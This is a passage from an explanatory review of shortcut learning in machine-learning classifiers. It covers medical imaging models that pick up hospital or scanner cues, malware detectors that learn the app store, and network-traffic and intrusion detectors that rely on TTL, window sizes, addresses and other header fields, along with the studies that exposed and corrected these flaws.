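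The perfect separation shows that the department is highly available, but it predicts pneumonia poorly. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and about 93% of these radiographs came from the wards. By the formula above, ranking patients by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia model used the department, but using it would have improved the model's predictions very little. Such a cue would predict pneumonia better if one scanner served intensive care and another served outpatients.

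### Cropping to the lungs

Cropping is an obvious way to remove tokens and printed text at the edges of an image. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried it with networks that distinguished COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They used software to locate the lungs and crop each radiograph to a rectangle around them. They also avoided several known problems in earlier datasets, such as images copied from journal articles and comparisons between adults with COVID-19 and children with pneumonia.

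In one experiment, all the COVID-19 training images came from a German hospital and all the pneumonia images from NIH. The network's AUC was 1.00 on new images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. The perfect score was suspicious because radiologists don't reliably diagnose COVID-19 from a radiograph alone. The rectangle should have excluded most of the side markers that DeGrave and colleagues swapped, so the network probably had other ways to recognise the source.

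Ben Ahmed and colleagues then took both classes from the health system of the Valencia region in Spain, where one team had prepared all the images in the same way. The AUC was 0.96 on sources used in training and 0.63 on other sources. This would be expected if a common origin removed only some of the misleading cues. The pneumonia images predated the pandemic, so equipment or patient positioning could still have differed between the classes. The two experiments also used different outside sources, which makes the improvement from 0.38 to 0.63 hard to interpret.

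The researchers acknowledge they can't attribute the gap to any one cause. They also trained the first network further on 80 COVID-19 images from the Spanish collection and 80 pneumonia images from a Stanford collection, and its accuracy on those collections improved. They suggest the extra training helped the network ignore source-specific features. But each new collection again supplied only one class, so the network could have improved by learning to recognise two more sources.

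### Malware from the same store

Malware researchers face the same problem when their benign and malicious apps come from different stores. In AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese stores.

Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play and trained new classifiers. They used the input features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

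| Features | Source of malware | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese stores | 0.994 | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.846 |
| Opseqs | Chinese stores | 0.972 | 0.822 | 0.883 |
| Opseqs | Google Play | 0.948 | 0.713 | 0.734 |

With the Drebin features, recall fell by 0.118 but accuracy fell by only 0.014. One app in eleven was malware, so missing more of it lowered accuracy by about 0.011. A classifier that labelled every app benign would have had an accuracy of 0.909.

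The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app, which is direct evidence that the classifier had learned something about where apps came from. The fall in recall is less direct evidence, because Arp and his co-authors trained a separate classifier on each dataset. Recall may have fallen because malware that gets past Google's checks is harder to distinguish from ordinary apps. Both classifiers were also linear, so the experiment doesn't show how a neural network would behave.

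In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested five malware detectors, including neural networks, and ran the trained detectors on apps from other stores. The comparisons below give the range of F1 scores across the detectors, on test sets that were 10% malware.

| Training apps | Test apps | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign from Google Play, malware from other stores | Same pairing | 0.81–0.94 |
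| Benign from Google Play, malware from other stores | Reversed pairing | 0.06–0.08 |
| All from Google Play | All from Google Play | 0.52–0.84 |
| All from Google Play | All from other stores | 0.23–0.30 |
| Both classes split evenly between sources | All from Google Play | 0.58–0.80 |
| Both classes split evenly between sources | All from other stores | 0.47–0.78 |

On the reversed pairing, the detectors scored below 0.18, the F1 that flagging every app would give. They had evidently learned to treat an app's store as a sign of whether it was malicious. Deleting store addresses would probably not prevent this. Ramda, one of the neural networks, focuses on permissions, sensitive system functions and the messages apps exchange, yet its F1 fell from 0.844 to 0.061.

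The detectors trained only on Google Play apps also did badly on apps from other stores. They could not have used the store as a shortcut, because every training app came from the same one. Apps from other stores must therefore differ in other ways, and those differences may also explain some of the large drop in performance on the reversed pairing. Training on both sources, with equal numbers of benign and malicious apps from each, avoided most of the drop.

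### Other reasons for an external loss

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes changes in the patient population, disease rates, how a disease appears, how equipment produces images, and how people label them. Several of these could have affected the pneumonia study. Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. Most of its radiographs came from inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

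Differences in labelling can also raise an external score. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on NIH images, whose labels came from software that searched radiology reports, then tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi labelled by panels of radiologists. On the findings each site shared with NIH, DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The researchers consider the rise consistent with cleaner labels.

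A short calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a share α of the images labelled positive are really negative, a share β of those labelled negative are really positive, and the errors are otherwise random. The measured AUC is then

$$A_{\text{measured}}=\tfrac12+(1-\alpha-\beta)\left(A_{\text{true}}-\tfrac12\right).$$

A model with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.82 if 20% of the positive labels were wrong and all the negative ones were right. If the model were then tested at a hospital with perfect labels, the gain from better labels could hide a loss of up to 0.08 from shortcuts.

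The results also depend on the measure used. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid build-up in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although its AUC for that finding stayed above 0.82. The network still ranked patients well, but the cut-off that Chapagai and colleagues had chosen on NIH data no longer suited its scores. A new cut-off might reverse much of the drop in detection without changing which cues the network uses.

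In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 classifier on 300 radiographs from one model of Fujifilm scanner at one Spanish hospital. They kept the labelling criteria and the disease rate constant. The classifier's AUC was 0.098 lower at a second hospital with the same scanner model. The drop was 0.189 on that hospital's Carestream scanner and 0.335 on its General Electric scanner, where the classifier performed at chance.

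The researchers attribute the largest loss to the General Electric detector's linear response to X-rays, since the other two respond logarithmically. This is plausible, but the General Electric scanner also processes images differently, and each test set had only 94 images from different patients. Every training image came from the same scanner model, so the classifier could not have learned to use the scanner as a shortcut. Unfamiliar image characteristics can evidently greatly reduce a classifier's performance even when the scanner did not predict the label in training.

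Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, checked whether a different mix of cases could explain an external loss. Their classifiers examined microscope slides of breast tissue for atypical growths and cancer. At a new hospital, the share of benign slides that the classifiers correctly cleared fell from 48–53% to 0–7%. The researchers reweighted the original data to match the new hospital's mix of lesions. For an AUC, this amounts to

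$$A_{\text{expected}}=\sum_{b,a}q_b\,r_a\,A_{ba},$$

where $q_b$ is the share of the new hospital's benign slides that are of type *b*, $r_a$ is the share of its atypical slides that are of type *a*, and $A_{ba}$ is the AUC for telling those two types apart in the original data. The expected AUC was 0.77–0.83, but the actual one was 0.45–0.60, so the mix of cases explains little of the loss.

A separate classifier could tell the two hospitals' slides apart perfectly, even from patches of fat, which contain no diagnostic information. The new hospital's benign slides had also shifted in almost exactly the direction that separated the hospitals. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that differences in how the hospitals produced the images caused the shift. The evidence is good, but only 15 of the new hospital's slides were atypical, and correcting for these differences restored only a little of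 the lost performance in three of the four models.

Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, tried to divide the loss in performance between its causes. Their networks outlined multiple sclerosis lesions in scans of 53 patients from four centres, and seven people drew outlines for comparison. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the old data from the new, then used the classifiers' outputs to reweight the old data so that it resembled the new in one respect at a time. They used Shapley values to calculate each cause's share of the loss. They attributed an average loss of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to image acquisition when the person drawing the outlines changed, and 2.6% to annotation and 6.5% to acquisition when the centre changed. The standard deviations ranged from 5.8% to 9.1%,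 so individual cases could differ widely from these averages.

Reweighting also requires some old images that resemble the new ones. If a classifier can identify the hospital almost perfectly, as in the pneumonia and breast studies, there may be too few such images for any weighting to work. Matching cases by design, as in the experiment with equal pneumonia rates, avoids this problem.

### Cues that carry over

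An external test can't detect a cue that works equally well at both sources. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse and score well at any hospital where the test images include treated patients. It would then miss patients arriving at the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most and don't yet have a tube. Testing on untreated patients from the original hospital would expose this cue better than testing on treated patients from a new one. Researchers who study network traffic can also record new traffic and choose which cues to change.

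## Network traffic: packet headers, flow columns and recollected data

Network researchers can build a test network, attack it and record the traffic, whereas hospital researchers have to work with the patients and scanners they have. The choices network researchers make create many of the shortcuts in traffic datasets. They can remove a cue by changing the choice that created it and recording again, instead of deleting the cue from the data afterwards.

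### What a traffic record contains

Computers exchange data in packets. Each packet begins with headers, which contain instructions for delivering and handling it, followed by the content. Encryption usually hides the content but leaves the main headers readable. *Online Network Traffic Classification Based on External Attention and Convolution* (2023) lists twelve fields in the Internet Protocol (IP) header, including the source and destination addresses, the packet's length and its time-to-live (TTL). The sender sets the TTL to a starting value, often 64 or 128, and each router subtracts one so that a lost packet can't circulate forever. The TTL on arrival therefore depends on the sender's operating system and the number of routers crossed.

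Most connections also use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which has its own header. Its two port numbers direct the data to the right program on each machine. A server usually waits on a fixed port, such as 443 for encrypted web pages, while the user's machine picks a temporary port for each connection. The machines use sequence and acknowledgment numbers to track which data have arrived. The window size limits how much more data the other machine may send.

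A flow is the set of packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and protocol. Intrusion detectors often receive one row per flow. CICFlowMeter, a widely used program, summarises each flow in about 80 columns, such as the average packet length and the gaps between packets. A few columns come directly from headers, including the initial window size in each direction.

### How a test network marks its attacks

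Outsiders can seldom label real traffic reliably because so much is private and encrypted. Researchers who generate both the attacks and the ordinary traffic know the correct label for every flow, but the machines, software and timetable they choose also leave traces in the data. Addresses and dates were two such traces in the collection that Roy and Minu audited. Dates also matter in CIC-IDS2017, a Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity benchmark recorded from Monday to Friday in one week of July 2017. According to *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025), Monday contains only ordinary traffic, and the attacks took place on the other four days.

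According to FKIE-CAD's catalogue entry *cic ids2017*, the version of CIC-IDS2017 intended for machine learning leaves out addresses. Less obvious fields can still reveal how the researchers arranged the network. For example, if the attacking machine is one router further away than the ordinary users, the TTL distinguishes its traffic from theirs.

Window sizes depend on the quality of the connection. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same apps on a stable 100-megabit connection and on a 10-megabit one with long delays and lost packets. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

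$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where *P* and *Q* give the probability of each value *v* in the two recordings. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.36 for window size but only 0.06 for the length of the TCP data. If a laboratory ran its attacks over one link and its ordinary traffic over another, window size could therefore become a shortcut even if the attacks themselves had no effect on it.

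### Finding a shortcut and recording again

Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *In Search of netUnicorn*, tested this with a detector for password guessing, in which an attacker tries one common password after another on a web service. Their netUnicorn software runs a recording plan on many machines at once, so the plan is easy to change. They recorded training traffic on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara, using more than 40 small computers in places such as the library and dormitories. The test traffic came from machines at three commercial cloud providers.

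The table gives F1 scores for four models on the original recording (round 0) and two new ones. All four were trained on 84 CICFlowMeter columns. Two are neural networks: a multilayer perceptron, which is a plain layered network, and TabNet, which is designed for tabular data. The other two, gradient boosting and a random forest, combine decision trees.

| Model | Round 0, campus | Round 0, cloud | Round 1, campus | Round 1, cloud | Round 2, campus | Round 2, cloud |
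|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TabNet | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

After round 0, the researchers used a program called Trustee to extract from each model a small decision tree that imitates its outputs. The tree's rules give a readable, approximate description of the model. The first rule in all four trees tested whether the TTL was at most 63. Nearly all the machines that produced ordinary traffic had the same TTL because the campus network has a flat structure. Most errors on the cloud data were false alarms, as one would expect if the models treated an unfamiliar TTL as a sign of attack.

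The trees alone are weaker evidence than they look. A common measure of how well a tree *t* imitates a model *f* is the share of inputs on which they agree,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[t(x_i)=f(x_i)\big].$$

All four models labelled the round 0 training data perfectly, so imitating a model on those data is the same task as predicting the correct label, and the tree would be the same whichever columns the model used. The tree shows that TTL is enough to classify the dataset, much as a partial-input test would. LIME and SHAP, two other explanation methods, give more direct evidence about the models because they change the inputs and measure the effect on the outputs. Both ranked TTL as the most important column for all 100 flows the researchers examined. A still more direct test would be to change the TTL of the misclassified cloud flows to the usual campus value and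 run the original models again.

In round 1, Beltiukov and colleagues used a more varied mix of machines. Scores on the cloud data rose by 0.12 at most, and gradient boosting did not improve. The new trees first split on a different column, the window size in the server's first packet. An overloaded server may reduce its window, so this column could be weak evidence of an attack. The researchers considered it a shortcut because it should have been only weakly related to the label and because the models still did badly on the cloud data.

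For round 2, the researchers modified the attack program to open a separate connection for each password, which slowed the attack. They also recorded a larger and more varied set of ordinary traffic. All four models then scored at least 0.92 on the cloud data. The leading columns were the average size of the segments sent to the server and two measures of how much packet lengths varied. These are plausible signs of an attacker who repeats nearly the same request.

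Removing the window-size cue may not explain all of the improvement, because round 2 changed several things at once. Each password attempt now produced one flow, and the malicious share of the training data rose from 12% to 40%. The perceptron also did better on the cloud data than on its own training data, which suggests that the cloud traffic was easier to classify than the new campus traffic.

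A retraining test shows how much deleting the suspect column would have helped. All scores below are on the cloud data.

| Training data | Perceptron | Gradient boosting | Random forest | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Round 0 without TTL | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Round 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Round 1 without the window column | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
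| Round 2 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Deleting the column helped both neural networks in both rounds, which is further evidence that relying on it had hurt their predictions. Gradient boosting got worse each time, presumably because it used another column that reflected the campus setup, as a model can when columns duplicate each other. New recordings were more reliable than deletion because they could weaken several such cues at once, including ones the researchers had not identified. They also took little extra code. The original recording plan was 80 lines, and the two revisions added 10 and 20. Recording more traffic under the original plan gave scores of 0.51 to 0.57 in the first round and 0.67 to 0.82 in the next.

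The final models had no obvious shortcut in their trees, but they still depended on details of the attack program. When the researchers switched to another password-guessing program, F1 fell to about 0.85 because the models missed more attacks. Training on traffic from both programs raised F1 to about 0.93.

### A packet count against a neural detector

A cue can also come from the timing of an attack within a recording. Arp and his co-authors examined a 119-minute recording of Mirai, malicious software that takes over internet-connected devices, on a wireless network with three computers and nine such devices. The developers of Kitsune, an intrusion detector, had used this recording to test their system. Kitsune is built from autoencoders, which are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input, and it treats packets that it reproduces badly as suspicious. It calculates 115 features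 for each packet, passes them to 12 autoencoders and uses another autoencoder to combine the results.

For comparison, Arp and his co-authors counted packets in a sliding ten-second window. Using a stretch of clean traffic, they found the lower and upper quartiles of the count, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and raised an alarm whenever it fell outside the range

$$\big[\,Q_1-1.5(Q_3-Q_1),\ Q_3+1.5(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big].$$

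| Detector | AUC | Attack packets caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, 115 features | 0.968 | 88.2% |
| Packet count alone | 0.998 | 99.6% |

This resembles a partial-input test. It shows that a neural network is hardly needed to detect the attack in this recording, but not that Kitsune relies on packet counts. Kitsune learns from traffic that its developers assume is ordinary, so it has no attack labels from which to learn a shortcut in the usual sense. The problem is in the evaluation, because detecting such an obvious attack doesn't test whether the other features are useful.

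A sudden rise in traffic may be a legitimate sign that malware is spreading. But all ordinary activity also seems to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes, even though the devices are still there. Arp and his co-authors suspect that the developers merged separate recordings. The attack would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic on a busy network, so a simple count might miss it.

### CIC-IDS2017 and its corrected versions

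Engelen, Flood and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pillars of Sand* that the ordinary and attack traffic in intrusion datasets often has so little variety that it is trivial to classify. Some datasets also contain mistakes, which researchers have documented in particular detail for CIC-IDS2017.

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reported problems at every stage of the dataset's production, from generating the traffic to building flows, calculating columns and assigning labels. For example, CICFlowMeter ended a TCP flow at the first FIN packet. A FIN packet means only that one side has finished sending, so later packets could become a separate flow. Engelen and colleagues released a corrected version of the program. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also lists duplicated columns, miscalculated values and wrongly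 identified protocols.

Errors like these may create shortcuts as well as noise. If an attack program closes its connections in an unusual way, for example, the leftover fragments could occur mainly in attacks, and a classifier could learn to recognise the fragments. Correcting the data can therefore raise or lower a detector's score. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* found flaws in the labels and the packet recording that considerably affected the results.

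Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the investigation to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a similar dataset recorded a year later. Corrected versions of both datasets are now available. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) describes another corrected version, LYCOS-IDS2017, whose developers rewrote the flow-building program instead of repairing it.

Corrected data can still give a misleading score. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) started with the improved version of CIC-IDS2017 and removed addresses, ports and timestamps. Zaro also removed 384,774 flows, about 18%, because they were exact duplicates or had the same column values as a flow with a different label. Four detectors then caught at least 99.9% of attacks under a random split, with a threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary flows.

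Next, Zaro left one attack family at a time out of the training data and tested the retrained detectors on that family. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught for each of the four largest families and the average for all six.

| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding from one source (DoS) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
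| Flooding from many sources (DDoS) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scanning | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Average of all six | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

The distributed flood was probably easy to catch because the other kind of flood remained in the training data. Low scores on the other families don't prove that the detectors used a shortcut, since a new attack may look different from the known ones. Two detectors trained only on ordinary traffic did even worse on average, catching 10.5% and 4.6%.

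The results show that even with the obvious metadata removed, a random-split score doesn't reliably predict how well a detector will catch new attacks. Training on the earliest 70% of each family and testing on the rest was only slightly more informative. The three detectors Zaro tested this way still caught 96.2–99.8% of known attacks, presumably because later traffic in the same recording came from the same machines and programs.

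Detection of an unseen family can also vary with the random sample. Across five runs with different samples, the random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and less than 26% in the other three. On the improved 2018 dataset, average detection of unseen families was higher for the random forest (83.3%) and XGBoost (71.0%), but the convolutional network still caught only 28.5%.

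Zaro kept the initial window sizes, one of which was a shortcut in the netUnicorn experiment. Retraining the detectors without them and testing again on unseen families would show whether the window sizes hurt generalization here too.

### Header fields in encrypted traffic

Other classifiers try to identify the app or website behind an encrypted connection. Many recent ones are large networks pretrained on the raw bytes of packets, so they can use any header field left in the input as a cue.

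In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) studied ET-BERT, which adapts the design of the language model BERT to network packets. The model had to identify which of 120 websites a single packet came from. When packets were split at random, its accuracy was 97.4%, but most connections had packets in both the training and test data. Each side of a TCP connection starts counting at a random number, so a connection's packets have sequence and acknowledgment numbers in a narrow range that other connections are unlikely to share. Kostas and his co-authors described the same kind of leak for packet identification numbers. An optional timestamp in the TCP header similarly identifies the connection.

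| Test of ET-BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Numbers and timestamps randomised in test packets only | 19.5% |
| Numbers and timestamps randomised in training and test packets | 52.2% |
| Whole connections kept together, fields unchanged | 28.0% |

When Zhao and colleagues changed only the test data, accuracy fell by 77.9 points, and retraining restored 32.7 points. The initial loss is strong evidence that the trained network relied on these fields. Unfamiliar inputs probably don't explain it, because sequence numbers start at random values anyway and a single packet with a random number looks much like any other.

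The last row shows how much performance falls when the network can no longer match connections, with every field left unchanged. Some of that fall is probably due to the smaller training set. For this split, the researchers removed training data so that every website had about the same number of packets, which left the network with fewer examples of the common websites.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, measured the effect of individual fields with a simple linear classifier. They first trained it on one field alone and recorded how far its F1 score fell when they split the data by whole connections instead of by random packets. Then they retrained it on all the fields except that one. The table gives both losses in percentage points for ISCXVPN (ordinary and VPN traffic) and USTC-TFC (traffic from malware and harmless apps).

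| Field | ISCXVPN, field alone | ISCXVPN, field removed | USTC-TFC, field alone | USTC-TFC, field removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source address | 13.7 | 1.2 | 25.2 | 0.2 |
| Destination port | 48.0 | 0.1 | 28.1 | 1.9 |
| Acknowledgment number | 28.4 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Window size | 29.3 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

The destination port can identify a connection by accident. It is the server's fixed port in packets from the user, but in replies it is the user's temporary port, which few other connections share. Removing the destination port barely lowers accuracy because other fields identify the connection too.

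Yu and colleagues also varied how many source addresses appeared in both the training and test data. Accuracy was 33 points higher for the linear classifier and 32 points higher for ET-BERT when all the addresses were shared than when none were. After the researchers hid hardware addresses, packet counters, IP addresses and ports, the gain was only about 8 points. The remaining gain suggests that a machine's traffic is recognisable even without those fields.

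In another experiment, researchers replaced IP addresses with zeros, first only in the test data and then in the training data too. ET-BERT classified websites, while two other pretrained networks, YaTC and NetMamba, classified the USTC-TFC traffic. The scores are F1 percentages.

| Model | Original addresses | Zeros in test data only | Zeros in training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
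| YaTC | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

Yu and colleagues attribute most of the losses for YaTC and NetMamba to the mismatch between training and test inputs, because retraining restored the scores. But the retrained networks may have found substitutes for the addresses. When the researchers gave each connection different addresses instead of zeros, YaTC lost 10.4 points and NetMamba 11.2, almost as much as with zeros. These packets still contained addresses, so the unfamiliar zeros can't be the main reason for the loss, and it is more likely that the models relied on the addresses to some extent.

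The importance of a field varies between datasets. When Wang and colleagues replaced addresses and ports with zeros in six datasets, NetMamba's accuracy fell by 1.4 to 10.3 points. Zeroing the TTL or the window size lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points and sometimes raised it slightly. Those two fields were a much bigger problem in the netUnicorn recordings, where the campus setup had tied them closely to the label. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues tested on traffic from the same datasets and left other identifying fields in place.

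### When an address or port is a fair signal

Reviews of encrypted-traffic classifiers disagree about using addresses and ports. *SoK* (2025) advises against relying on either. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018) gives an example in favour of using addresses, since a classifier can use Google's known addresses to narrow the possibilities to Google's applications.

Distinguishing servers' addresses from users' helps reconcile the two positions. A server's address often carries information about the service, while a laboratory computer's address only identifies the machine the researchers happened to use. Zhao and colleagues found that addresses were still useful when they kept whole connections together. Removing the addresses lowered a random forest's F1 for recognising websites from 78.0% to 39.4%. Some of the information in the addresses is probably real, since repeated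 visits to a website often reach the same servers. It would become unreliable if the site moved to another host or shared its servers with many others. Zhao and colleagues treat keeping addresses as a legitimate choice that produces a more specialised model.

The same distinction applies to ports. The server's port is good evidence of which service someone is using, and experts chose it as a feature long before neural networks became common. The user's temporary port indicates almost nothing beyond the individual connection. Even the server's port is poor evidence of an attack if the recording contains no ordinary use of the service under attack. A detector trained on such data could learn that every login to that service is malicious.

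It is usually better to keep attackers' addresses in a separate list of known offenders than to have the classifier learn them. Attackers can change addresses with little effort, and an operator can remove an outdated address more easily from a list than from a neural network's weights.

Researchers can prevent some of these problems when they plan a recording. In the netUnicorn experiment, ordinary users and attackers contacted the same web service, so a classifier could not tell them apart by the server's address and port. Swapping the machines that play the two roles halfway through would also keep it from telling them apart by their own addresses, or by any TTL difference that came from a machine's place in the network.
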